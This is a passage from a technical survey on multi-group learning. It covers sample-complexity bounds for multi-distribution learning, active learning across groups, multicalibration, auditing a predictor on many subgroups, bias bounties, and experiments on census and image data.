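Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao proved this for finite classes, with ln|H| in place of d, by treating learning as a game. The learner puts weights on the benchmarks, and an opponent puts weights on the groups. In each round, the learner moves weight to benchmarks that do well on the opponent's mixture of groups, and the opponent moves weight to groups where the learner does badly. Averaging the learner's weights over all rounds gives a randomized predictor close to the minimax target.

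The learner needs only one example from the mixture for each update, because every benchmark can be scored on it. The opponent needs k examples, one from each group, to estimate the learner's error on every group. Drawing fresh examples for the opponent each round would multiply the total number of examples by k. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao avoid this by reusing each batch of k examples for k rounds, so the total is the sum of the examples the two players need.

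But the number of examples needed must grow at least in proportion to k, whereas with a shared sample it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Even estimating one predictor's error on a group to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples from that group. An example requested from one group doesn't count towards the others, while a record in a shared sample counts towards every group the person belongs to.

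The saving comes from d appearing once instead of k times. This saving depends on the weaker target, for which one rule has to serve all groups. Deng and Qiao showed that if each group has a different error-free rule, the learner must in the worst case learn every group separately, according to *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026).

For infinite classes, the bound was an open problem until two papers solved it independently in 2023. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that uses the benchmark class only through ERM. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) comes within a slightly larger factor of that bound. Peng starts from a method that needs about 1/ε⁴ examples and uses it, at a coarser tolerance,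 to narrow the range of group errors in each round of a better method. Repeating this step lowers the exponent from 4 to 3, then to 8/3 and 5/2, and eventually close to 2.

Both results require a predictor from outside H. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner that must return a single predictor from H can need d·k/ε² examples, which removes the whole advantage. A weighted majority vote also gives fixed answers, but Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao guarantee only that its error is at most twice the minimax error plus ε.

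More recent work refines the bound in three ways.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) shows that less data is enough when the minimax error, ν, is small. Its bound is (d + k)·(ν + ε)/ε², which is 3% of the general bound if ν is 2% and ε is 1%.

*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many times the learner must stop and decide where to sample next, which matters if every round means a new recruitment drive. About √k rounds, or roughly ten for 100 groups, are enough for the (d + k)/ε² bound, while the best known single-round method needs d·k/ε² samples. If one benchmark is error-free on every group, three rounds are enough to reduce the number of samples needed from about d·k/ε to (d·√k + k)/ε.

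The third result is negative. Hanashiro and colleagues assume that one benchmark makes the best possible prediction for every input in every group, and that labels differ from it with a probability safely below 1/2. For a single group, such limited noise lowers the data requirement to about d/ε, so one might hope for (d + k)/ε with k groups. They prove that the learner needs at least about

d/ε + k · min{ 1/ε², d/ε }.

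With d = 10, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, the hoped-for figure is 6,000 examples, but the lower bound is about 51,000, roughly as many as learning every group separately would take. The obstacle is verification, because a learner that has found a good rule for most groups must still find the groups where that rule falls short. Distinguishing an error of 25% from 26% takes about 1/ε² examples per group unless the learner first works out the group's best rule. This is consistent with the fast rates for multi-group learning, which also require enough examples from each group to learn its best rule.

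Hanashiro and colleagues also consider a target closer to the multi-group one, in which the learner must match each group's own lowest error without knowing what it is. This requirement adds a term of order k·√d/ε, even if the learner can return a different predictor for each group. The extra term dominates only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 400 for a tolerance of 0.05.

### Choosing which examples to label

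Examples are often much easier to get than labels. A hospital may have thousands of scans from every group but only a few hours of a radiologist's time to label them. In active learning, the learner sees the unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled.

With a single group, the standard method keeps a set of benchmarks that could still be the best and asks for labels only where they disagree. Labels elsewhere would change all their errors by the same amount. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that this fails for worst-group error. In their example, two rules disagree on half of each of two groups:

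| | Error where they disagree, group 1 | Error where they disagree, group 2 | Error where they agree, group 1 | Error where they agree, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 25% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Second rule | 34% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The first rule looks slightly better on the examples where the two rules disagree, with a worst-group error of 33% against 34%. Over all examples in groups 1 and 2, the first rule's errors are 12.5% and 41.7%, and the second rule's are 17% and 25%, so the second rule's worst-group error is lower by almost 17 percentage points. The learner did not detect this because it had no information that group 2 was harder.

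Their solution is to label some examples in the region of agreement too. All the remaining benchmarks give the same answers there, so the learner has only one error rate to estimate per group, which takes about 1/ε² labels regardless of d. The number of labels needed where the benchmarks disagree depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures how quickly that region shrinks as the learner rules out bad benchmarks. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

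k·d·θ²·(1 + ν²/ε²) + k/ε².

Zhang and Zhou replaced the product k·d with a sum. For tolerances that are small compared with ν, their bound is

θ·(d + k)·( ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε² ) + k·ν/ε².

With d = k = 50, θ = 2, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, Zhang and Zhou's method needs about 31,000 labels, up to constants and logarithms, compared with 60,000 for a learner that labels everything it samples. Rittler and Chaudhuri's bound gives 760,000, so their method is useful mainly when there are few groups and little noise. If some benchmark is error-free on every group, active learning needs about 900 labels instead of 10,000. In noisy problems, the term k·ν/ε² limits how many labels active learning can save, and Zhang and Zhou prove that no learner that returns a member of H can avoid this term.

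In the group-realizable setting, Rittler and Chaudhuri's simpler method runs an ordinary active learner on each group and uses the resulting rules to label a large new sample, with no further label requests. It then finds the benchmark with the lowest worst-group error on that sample. The number of labels it requests grows only with powers of ln(1/ε). If the groups are not realizable, its error can be three times the minimax error.

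### Calibration within every group

Unlike the criteria so far, which concern errors, calibration concerns predicted probabilities, and it comes in several strengths. In the definitions below, p(x) is the predicted probability that the label y is 1, and the residual is p(x) − y.

Multiaccuracy requires the average residual to be close to zero on every group. If the average predicted risk for women over 60 is 30%, about 30% of them should relapse.

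Multicalibration requires this separately at every predicted value, so that predictions are calibrated within every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, a 2026 paper discussed below, measures the violation on a group by adding up the residuals at each predicted value v, ignoring their signs:

Σ over v of | E[ (v − y) · 1{x in g and p(x) = v} ] |,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over the groups. Like some versions of the multi-group guarantee, it gives small groups less weight.

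Suppose half of a group's members have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and their records show which half each member is in. The next table gives three ways to predict for them.

| Prediction for high-risk members | Prediction for low-risk members | Multiaccurate | Calibrated | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 0.09 |

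The first predictor gives high-risk members low predictions and low-risk members high ones, but it is still multiaccurate because its average prediction is right. The second is perfectly calibrated but gives both kinds of member the same prediction. Calibration on a group therefore doesn't guarantee useful predictions unless the family also contains smaller groups that separate the members.

Outcome indistinguishability expresses these requirements as a test. A tester receives a person's record and a label, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the probability p(x), and either accepts or rejects. The predictor passes if no tester in a chosen family accepts real labels noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. If A(x, y) is 1 when the tester accepts and 0 otherwise, the difference between the two acceptance rates is

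E[ (y − p(x)) · ( A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) ) ].

A tester that accepts when x is in g and the label is 1 measures the average residual on g, so such testers enforce multiaccuracy. If testers also receive p(x), they can check each predicted value separately, which enforces multicalibration. Rothblum and Yona's original algorithm for multi-group learning works by passing tests like these.

### From calibration to low squared loss

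For the squared loss, a few lines of algebra connect these conditions to the multi-group guarantee. Take any benchmark h and write h − y as (h − p) + (p − y). Squaring gives

(h − y)² = (p − y)² + 2·(h − p)·(p − y) + (h − p)².

Averaging over the members of g and rearranging,

L(p | g) − L(h | g) = 2·E[ p·(p − y) | g ] − 2·E[ h·(p − y) | g ] − E[ (h − p)² | g ].

The last term can only help p. So if the residual's average product with p and its average product with h are both between −α and α on the group, then

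L(p | g) ≤ L(h | g) + 4α.

On g, p does nearly as well as h if the residual there is nearly uncorrelated with both p and h. Multiaccuracy requires the average residual to be near zero, and in that case an average product near zero means the residual is nearly uncorrelated with the predictor it is multiplied by. For an excess error of at most ε, α has to be ε/4.

Each of the two poor predictors in the table breaks one of these conditions. The backwards predictor's residual averages 0.8 when it predicts 0.9 and −0.8 when it predicts 0.1, so the residual is strongly correlated with the prediction. Its loss is higher than that of a benchmark that always predicts 0.5. The constant predictor's residual is uncorrelated with its prediction, but it is correlated with any benchmark that separates high-risk from low-risk members. Predicting the true risks gives a loss 0.16 lower than the constant predictor's.

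Multicalibration on g ensures the first condition. The developer can ensure the second by adding more groups to the family. If h predicts only 0 or 1, the average of h·(p − y) over g depends only on the members of g for whom h predicts 1, so the developer only needs to add those members as a group. If h predicts probabilities, the developer adds one group for each cut-off t, containing the members of g with h(x) above t. If H is a finite class of yes-or-no benchmarks, the family grows from |G| groups to at most |G|·(|H| + 1).

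### What calibration costs and what it adds

Enlarging the family costs little data, because the number of groups still appears only in a logarithm. The larger cost is in the tolerance. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a multicalibration error of at most ε takes about

ln|G| / ε³

examples, and that the exponent 3 is the best possible once the number of groups may grow even slowly as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes only about 1/ε², since a predictor that gives everyone the average risk is already calibrated. For a tolerance of 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Still, the new bound is a large improvement. The paper calculates that the first multicalibration algorithm, from 2018, needed about 1/ε⁷.

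A rough calculation explains the third power. Suppose the predictor can use K different probabilities. Rounding to the nearest one causes an error of about 1/K. Each probability is assigned to about n/K of the n examples, so its average residual is off by about √(K/n) by chance. These errors don't cancel across probabilities because the error measure ignores signs. Setting 1/K equal to √(K/n) gives K = n^(1/3), so the error is about n^(−1/3).

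To show that no learner can do better, the paper uses about 1/ε different inputs whose true probabilities rise in uneven steps. It chooses the groups so that a predictor can be multicalibrated only if it gets nearly every step right. This requires learning about 1/ε hidden bits, and each example provides only about ε² bits of information, so the learner needs about 1/ε³ examples.

This route is a poor choice if the only goal is low squared loss on every group. Keeping the excess error within each group of mass γ to about ε requires a weighted multicalibration error of order γ·ε, so the published bound on the number of examples becomes about 1/(γ³·ε³). Sleeping experts need about 1/(γ·ε²). With a tolerance of 0.05 and a smallest group of 20%, the multicalibration bound is a million examples and the sleeping-experts bound is 2,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods initially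 give a randomized predictor, but with sleeping experts the developer can average the predictions to remove the randomness.

In return for the extra data, multicalibration gives probabilities that remain useful when the loss changes. Suppose the family contains both g and the members of g whom a benchmark h flags. Among the members of g with a predicted risk of 0.3, multicalibration then implies that about 30% of those flagged have label 1, and so do about 30% of the others. Once p(x) is known, whether h flags someone adds no information, so the best decision at 0.3 is the same for both groups, however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a hospital decides that a missed cancer is five times as bad as a false alarm instead of ten, it only has to move its cut-off from 1/11 to 1/6. Theorists call a predictor that does well for many losses at once an omnipredictor. A predictor trained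 with sleeping experts for one weighting of misses against false alarms has no guarantee for another.

A hospital planning its beds may want to know how much the length of stay varies as well as its mean. Variance cannot be multicalibrated by itself, but it can be alongside the mean. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that each additional quantity multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. The mean and the average distance from it together take about 1/ε⁴ examples, and the mean, variance and skewness take about 1/ε⁵. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, those are 10,000 and 100,000 examples at a tolerance of 0.1, and 100 million and 10 billion at 0.01.

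## Testing a predictor on its groups

A developer who has less training data than the worst-case bounds require can still measure how well the finished predictor does on each group. An outside auditor has to do this anyway, because the auditor may not know how the developer trained the predictor.

### The audit

An error of 20% may be the best possible on one group and easy to avoid on another, so the auditor needs a competing rule for each group to compare the predictor against. The auditor uses two datasets that the developer did not train on, one to fit the competing rules and one for testing.

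1. List the groups and choose a tolerance before looking at the test data.
2. Fit a strong rule for each group on the first dataset, for example by running ERM on the group's members.
3. For each member of the group in the second dataset, subtract the rule's loss from the predictor's loss. The average of these differences estimates how much better the rule does on the group.
4. Compute an interval for each average, wide enough to allow for the number of comparisons.
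5. Report the interval for every group, along with both errors and the number of test members.

Without step 4, an audit of many groups will usually find a false violation. Suppose there are 200 disjoint groups with 1,000 test members each, and on every group the predictor and the competing rule are equally accurate but disagree about 20% of the members. The measured difference in accuracy on each group then has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and the largest of the 200 differences is typically about 3.9 points. On new data, that group's difference would probably be close to zero.

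Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the number of test members needed. The differences lie between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a single loss, so the same precision takes four times as many members. To ensure that no rule's true advantage exceeds its measured advantage by more than t, with K comparisons and a failure probability of δ, each group needs

m = 2·ln(K/δ) / t²

members. For 200 groups, a difference of 0.05 and 95% overall confidence, that is about 6,640 members of each group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample must contain about 332,000 records to include that many of its members. Intervals that are valid at both ends take slightly more, about 7,190 members.

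For yes-or-no predictions under the zero-one loss, an audit can need far fewer labels. The predictor and the rule have the same loss wherever they agree, so the auditor only needs labels for the members on whom they disagree. The auditor can measure this disagreement without labels. If the two disagree on 10% of a group, 6,640 members require about 664 labels. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, also reduces the number of members needed. When the disagreement is at most 10%, about 790 members are enough, or about 39,500 records for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

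The next table shows part of an imaginary report on 200 groups, with intervals from Hoeffding's inequality in percentage points.

| Group | Test members | Predictor's error | Rule's error | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40,000 | 12% | 11% | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| Men over 60 | 10,000 | 24% | 13% | 6.8 to 15.2 |
| Patients of one clinic | 400 | 18% | 12% | −15.2 to 27.2 |

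With a tolerance of 5 points, the predictor passes for women and fails for men over 60. The test is inconclusive for the clinic, so the auditor should not count it as a pass.

### What a pass means

Passing the test shows only that none of the tested rules does much better than the predictor. The rule fitted to a group may be worse than the group's best benchmark, especially if the auditor had few of its members to fit the rule on.

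If the benchmark class is small enough to list, the auditor can skip the fitting and test every benchmark on every group. With 1,000 benchmarks and 200 groups, the auditor makes 200,000 comparisons and needs about 12,160 members of each group. The audit then puts an upper limit on the excess error itself.

For larger classes, the auditor can try several kinds of rule. Testing five rules per group raises the requirement only from 6,640 members to about 7,920. At least one of the five should be trained on a larger group or the whole population, because a rule trained only on a small group may be too weak to expose a bad predictor.

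### Why searching for a violation is a learning problem

A rich family contains too many groups to test one by one, so the auditor must search for the group where the predictor does worst. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a 2018 paper by Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu, shows that this kind of search is as hard as agnostic learning. Their proof concerns parity criteria, but a short argument gives a similar result for excess error.

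Take a predictor f and a competing rule h, both giving yes-or-no answers, and keep only the people about whom they disagree. Mark each person 1 if h is right and 0 if f is right. For any group g, the advantage of h, weighted by the group's share of the sample, is then

Pₙ(g) · ( Lₙ(f | g) − Lₙ(h | g) ) = (members of g marked 1 − members of g marked 0) / n.

The worst group is therefore the one that best separates the 1s from the 0s. We can find it by running ERM on the marks, with the group family as the benchmark class. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* uses this reduction to apply standard training methods to the search for groups.

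The argument also works in reverse. Take any classification problem with labels 0 and 1, and let f be "always 0" and h be "always 1". They disagree about everyone, and h is right about exactly the people with label 1. The group with the largest weighted gap is the one that gives the fewest mistakes when we predict 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. So a fast method that always found the worst group could also solve ERM over G for any data, a problem that can be intractable even for groups defined by flat boundaries.

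Deng and colleagues note that standard training methods often succeed on such problems anyway. But a search that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists, because the method may have missed one. Finding a violation is much more informative, since anyone can check the group and the rule on fresh data.

The auditor can also search for the group and the rule together. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* does this by training a classifier that answers 0, 1 or "defer". The classifier scores zero when it defers to the existing predictor, gains a point when it corrects one of the predictor's mistakes, and loses a point when it gives a wrong answer where the predictor was right. The people for whom the classifier doesn't defer form the group, and its answers for them are the rule.

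The same paper tested this search on predicting income from census data for 13 US states. The search usually stopped after two to five corrections. The paper then compared the search's errors on 11 demographic groups with those of a method that corrected these groups one at a time. The search was not given the list of groups, but its error was only 1.8 percentage points higher on average, and it did better on five of the 11.

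### Paying outsiders to search

In a bias bounty, other people search for groups that the predictor handles badly, and submit each group with a rule that does better on it than the predictor does. Requiring a rule separates groups where the predictor can be improved from groups that are hard for any predictor. In face recognition, for example, any system may do poorly on pictures where something covers the face, in which case nobody could submit a better rule for them.

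The organizer checks each submission on a held-out dataset by computing the rule's advantage, weighted by the group's share of the data. This equals the reduction in overall error from adopting the rule for that group. For a tolerance ε, the organizer accepts a submission if the measured reduction is at least 3ε/4. If the dataset is large enough, every accepted submission reduces the true overall error by at least ε/2, and every rejected one would have reduced it by less than ε.

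Participants can learn about the held-out data from earlier decisions and adapt their submissions to it. The proof limits this by counting. If participants see only whether the organizer accepted each submission, everything they know about the held-out data is in that list of decisions. There can be at most 2/ε acceptances, because each one lowers the overall error by at least ε/2. The number of possible lists is therefore limited, and a union bound can cover every submission that any of them could lead to. For U submissions, the organizer needs

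65·ln(2U/δ) / ε³

held-out records.

A very long-running bounty therefore needs little more data than a short one, but even a short one needs a lot. With ε = δ = 0.05, 10,000 submissions require about 6.7 million records and a million submissions about 9.1 million. If participants had to fix all 10,000 submissions before seeing any decisions, 165,000 records would be enough. A tolerance of 0.05 is also coarse, because predictions for a group with a mass of 10% would have to improve by 50 percentage points to reach it. The paper mentions that adding noise to the checks would reduce the number of records needed by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 4.5 here.

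The organizer can cap the total cost in advance by paying in proportion to the reduction in overall error. At $1,000 per percentage point, the organizer pays at most $20,000 if the predictor starts with an error of 20%, apart from errors in measurement.

The algorithm puts each accepted rule at the front of a decision list, as Prepend does, so a new rule can undo an earlier rule's improvement on its group. After accepting a rule, the algorithm compares the new list with all its earlier versions on every group already in the list. If an earlier version does clearly better on a group, the algorithm goes back to using that version for the group. This keeps each group's error close to the lowest level it has reached.

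A bounty can't reveal errors on people who are missing from the data, and nobody can submit a better rule if the features it needs were never collected. But if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the organizer has a reason to collect better data on that group.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports the concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results. The algorithm partly addresses this by adopting accepted rules automatically, but the company still chooses the held-out data and the loss.

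### Experiments on census data

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* compares ordinary and multi-group training on 12 datasets from the US census. Nine come from California, New York and Florida, and the other three combine 18 states. The tasks are to predict whether a person has a job, earns more than $50,000 or has public health insurance. Deng and Hsu divided people by three attributes in turn, such as race, sex and age, which gave 54 to 450 nested groups.

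They trained four kinds of predictor: ERM on everyone, ERM on each group separately, Prepend, and MGL-Tree, their own algorithm for nested groups. They repeated this with simple benchmark classes (linear rules and small decision trees) and with two methods that combine many trees (random forests and XGBoost). In each of ten trials, they measured errors on a held-out 20% of the data.

On every dataset, MGL-Tree roughly matched or beat both versions of ERM. Its advantage was largest for trees with only two levels of questions, smaller for linear rules and smallest for random forests and XGBoost. So ordinary training came close when the model was flexible enough to learn different patterns for different groups. But a flexible model was not always enough. When predicting employment in California, MGL-Tree with linear rules beat an ordinary random forest on almost every group.

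On the California employment task, MGL-Tree gave 26 of the 36 smallest groups their own linear rule. Eight used the rule for the whole population, and two used the rule for all multiracial men. One likely reason so many groups benefited is that no single linear rule can express how age affects employment, since students and retired people both often have no job. The dataset was also large, with about 376,000 people.

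For income, MGL-Tree more often used the rule for everyone or for all White people. Prepend still chose rules for the smallest groups, and it had higher error than MGL-Tree on many groups. Deng and Hsu conclude that Prepend was overfitting, because some of those smallest groups had too few members to train a reliable rule.

Some of the groups were also too small to test reliably. The Florida income dataset contains only 267 people in its Native category. A held-out fifth is about 53 people, and dividing them by sex and age leaves about nine per group. Repeating the split ten times averages out some of the noise, but every split draws on the same 267 people.

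*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* also reports a test in which a program made the submissions. The test used census data from four states and started with a very simple predictor. The program then proposed a decision tree for each of 11 overlapping demographic groups in turn. Errors fell for most groups, but the order of the proposals affected the results. The algorithm accepted the trees for men and women in one order and rejected both in another.

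In the New York employment data, the two training orders differed by only 0.04 percentage points in overall error but by 6.5 points in error on Black New Yorkers. The paper describes the final errors as similar in both orders, which is true of the overall error but not of the error on this group. The held-out data included about 4,800 Black New Yorkers, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. An outsider could have submitted the list with the lower error on this group as a better rule for it, which would have reduced the other list's overall error by about 0.8 points. A developer can make the same check by training in several orders and comparing the results on each group.

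The New York list also shows why an auditor should not rely only on rules trained on the group being tested. For three racial groups, the algorithm replaced the tree trained on the group's members with an earlier version of the whole list, which was more accurate for that group.

### Simulations with small samples

Zhang and colleagues tested Shaky Prepend on artificial data, where the true pattern is known. In one simulation, two large groups overlapped four smaller ones, and the training sample had only 120 points. Over 20 runs, Group Prepend, the version without noise, had the lowest total loss and the lowest worst-group loss. Shaky Prepend came next, followed by sleeping experts and ordinary Prepend.

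This order differs from that of the theoretical bounds, where sleeping experts come first and Shaky Prepend's noise puts it ahead of Group Prepend. The bounds describe how errors shrink as samples grow, but with 120 points the constants and the choice of settings can matter more. Group Prepend and Shaky Prepend both require stronger evidence before correcting a small group, which probably explains why they beat ordinary Prepend.

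Another simulation tested choosing settings, such as the tolerance or the learning rate, by the lowest worst-group loss on validation data, which is the natural criterion for multi-group learning. With 26,000 training points this lowered the worst-group loss, but with 260 it was unreliable, and for sleeping experts it led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss. The worst group's loss is noisy when that group has few validation members, so with little data it is often safer to choose settings by total loss.

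Partial corrections gave lower losses than full corrections in a simulation with 200 points, although their theoretical bound is no better. All of these simulations used simple one-dimensional patterns, and they don't show how the methods would rank on medical or census data.

### When multicalibration helps

Developers usually try to achieve multicalibration by correcting a trained model using extra data. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections improve on ordinary training. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups.

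Hansen and colleagues compared two kinds of multicalibration algorithm. The original, from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), repeatedly finds a group whose predicted probabilities are inaccurate and corrects them. The other, by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, treats the problem as a game between two players. They also tried isotonic regression, a much simpler method that ignores groups and fits one increasing curve from a model's scores to the observed frequencies.

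The next table shows the calibration error on the worst group for some of the models. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The multicalibration column gives the result for the better of the two algorithms.

| Data and model | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
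| Health survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Health survey, support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall usually gained little. The neural network on the health survey improved by 0.010, which was less than the standard deviation between runs. Mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression.

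Naive Bayes and support vector machines, which often give poorly calibrated probabilities, gained much more. But on the health survey, the original algorithm gave the same results for all six types of model, including an accuracy of 83.5%. This is most likely because the best setting used all the data for the correction and left none for training the model. The neural network had an accuracy of 86.4% without any correction, so using a better model would have been more effective than correcting a bad one.

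The benefits were clearer for images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was in using tissue images to detect cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, where one model's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six and did best on online comments. It takes little computation and has no settings to choose, so it makes sense to try it first.

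The text models in this study had at most 90 million parameters, so the results may not apply to current language models, which are much larger. A 2024 study by Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to improve the confidence scores of language models, but as far as Hansen and colleagues know, it did not report results for protected groups.

Post-processing had shown little effect on tabular data, so *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) tests a newer method on text, skin-lesion images and photographs of faces as well as census data.

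Data used for the correction can't also train the model. On the mortgage data, a neural network had the lowest worst-group calibration error when the developer held out 40% of the data for the correction, but the highest accuracy when the developer held out only 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, ask whether the correction is worth this loss of training data. They analyse a method that gives each new model the previous model's prediction as an extra input and rounds the probabilities only once, at the end. Most earlier methods round them at every step, which splits the data into small batches. The new method doesn't necessarily need less data, because it requires a richer class of models.

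These experiments measured calibration, so they don't show how far each model was from the best benchmark on each group.

### When good results are misleading

An improvement on the training data may disappear on fresh data. In the census experiments with 11 groups, the gap between training and test errors generally grew as the algorithm added corrections, and it was larger for small groups. By the end the gap was usually below 10 percentage points and often below 5, but even 5 points can be more than the improvement expected from a correction. Hansen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they reused the training data for multicalibration. This sometimes worked, but on a credit dataset it raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

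Reusing one test set causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose a predictor fails an audit of 200 groups, and the developer repairs it and tries again on the same test data. If the auditor reports only "fail" each time, the developer learns very little about the data, and allowing up to ten attempts raises the number of members needed from each group only from 6,640 to about 8,480.

Most developers will want to know which groups failed, though. If the auditor names up to five of them, there are about 2.6 billion possible answers, and each could lead to a different repaired predictor. A union bound over all these predictors requires about 24,000 members of each group. Using a new test set for the second audit requires less data, because each of the two audits needs only about 7,190 members per group for 95% confidence overall.

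A predictor can also pass on a small group because the group has too few test members to show its errors. If it makes no mistakes on a group's 20 test members, its true error there could still be as high as 34% at the confidence level needed for testing 200 groups. Hansen and colleagues excluded groups with less than 0.5% of the data for this kind of reason, but in a dataset of 10,000 people that still allows groups of 50.

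Software that averages losses may silently skip a group that has no members in the test data, so the report should list such groups as untested. It should also include groups that the developer did not use in training, because corrections for other groups can raise the error on them. In the Oregon census data, for instance, corrections for young and middle-aged people raised the error on Native people, whose own correction came later. The test data contained fewer than 200 people from each racial minority, so part of that rise may be noise, and an auditor would need more records to tell.
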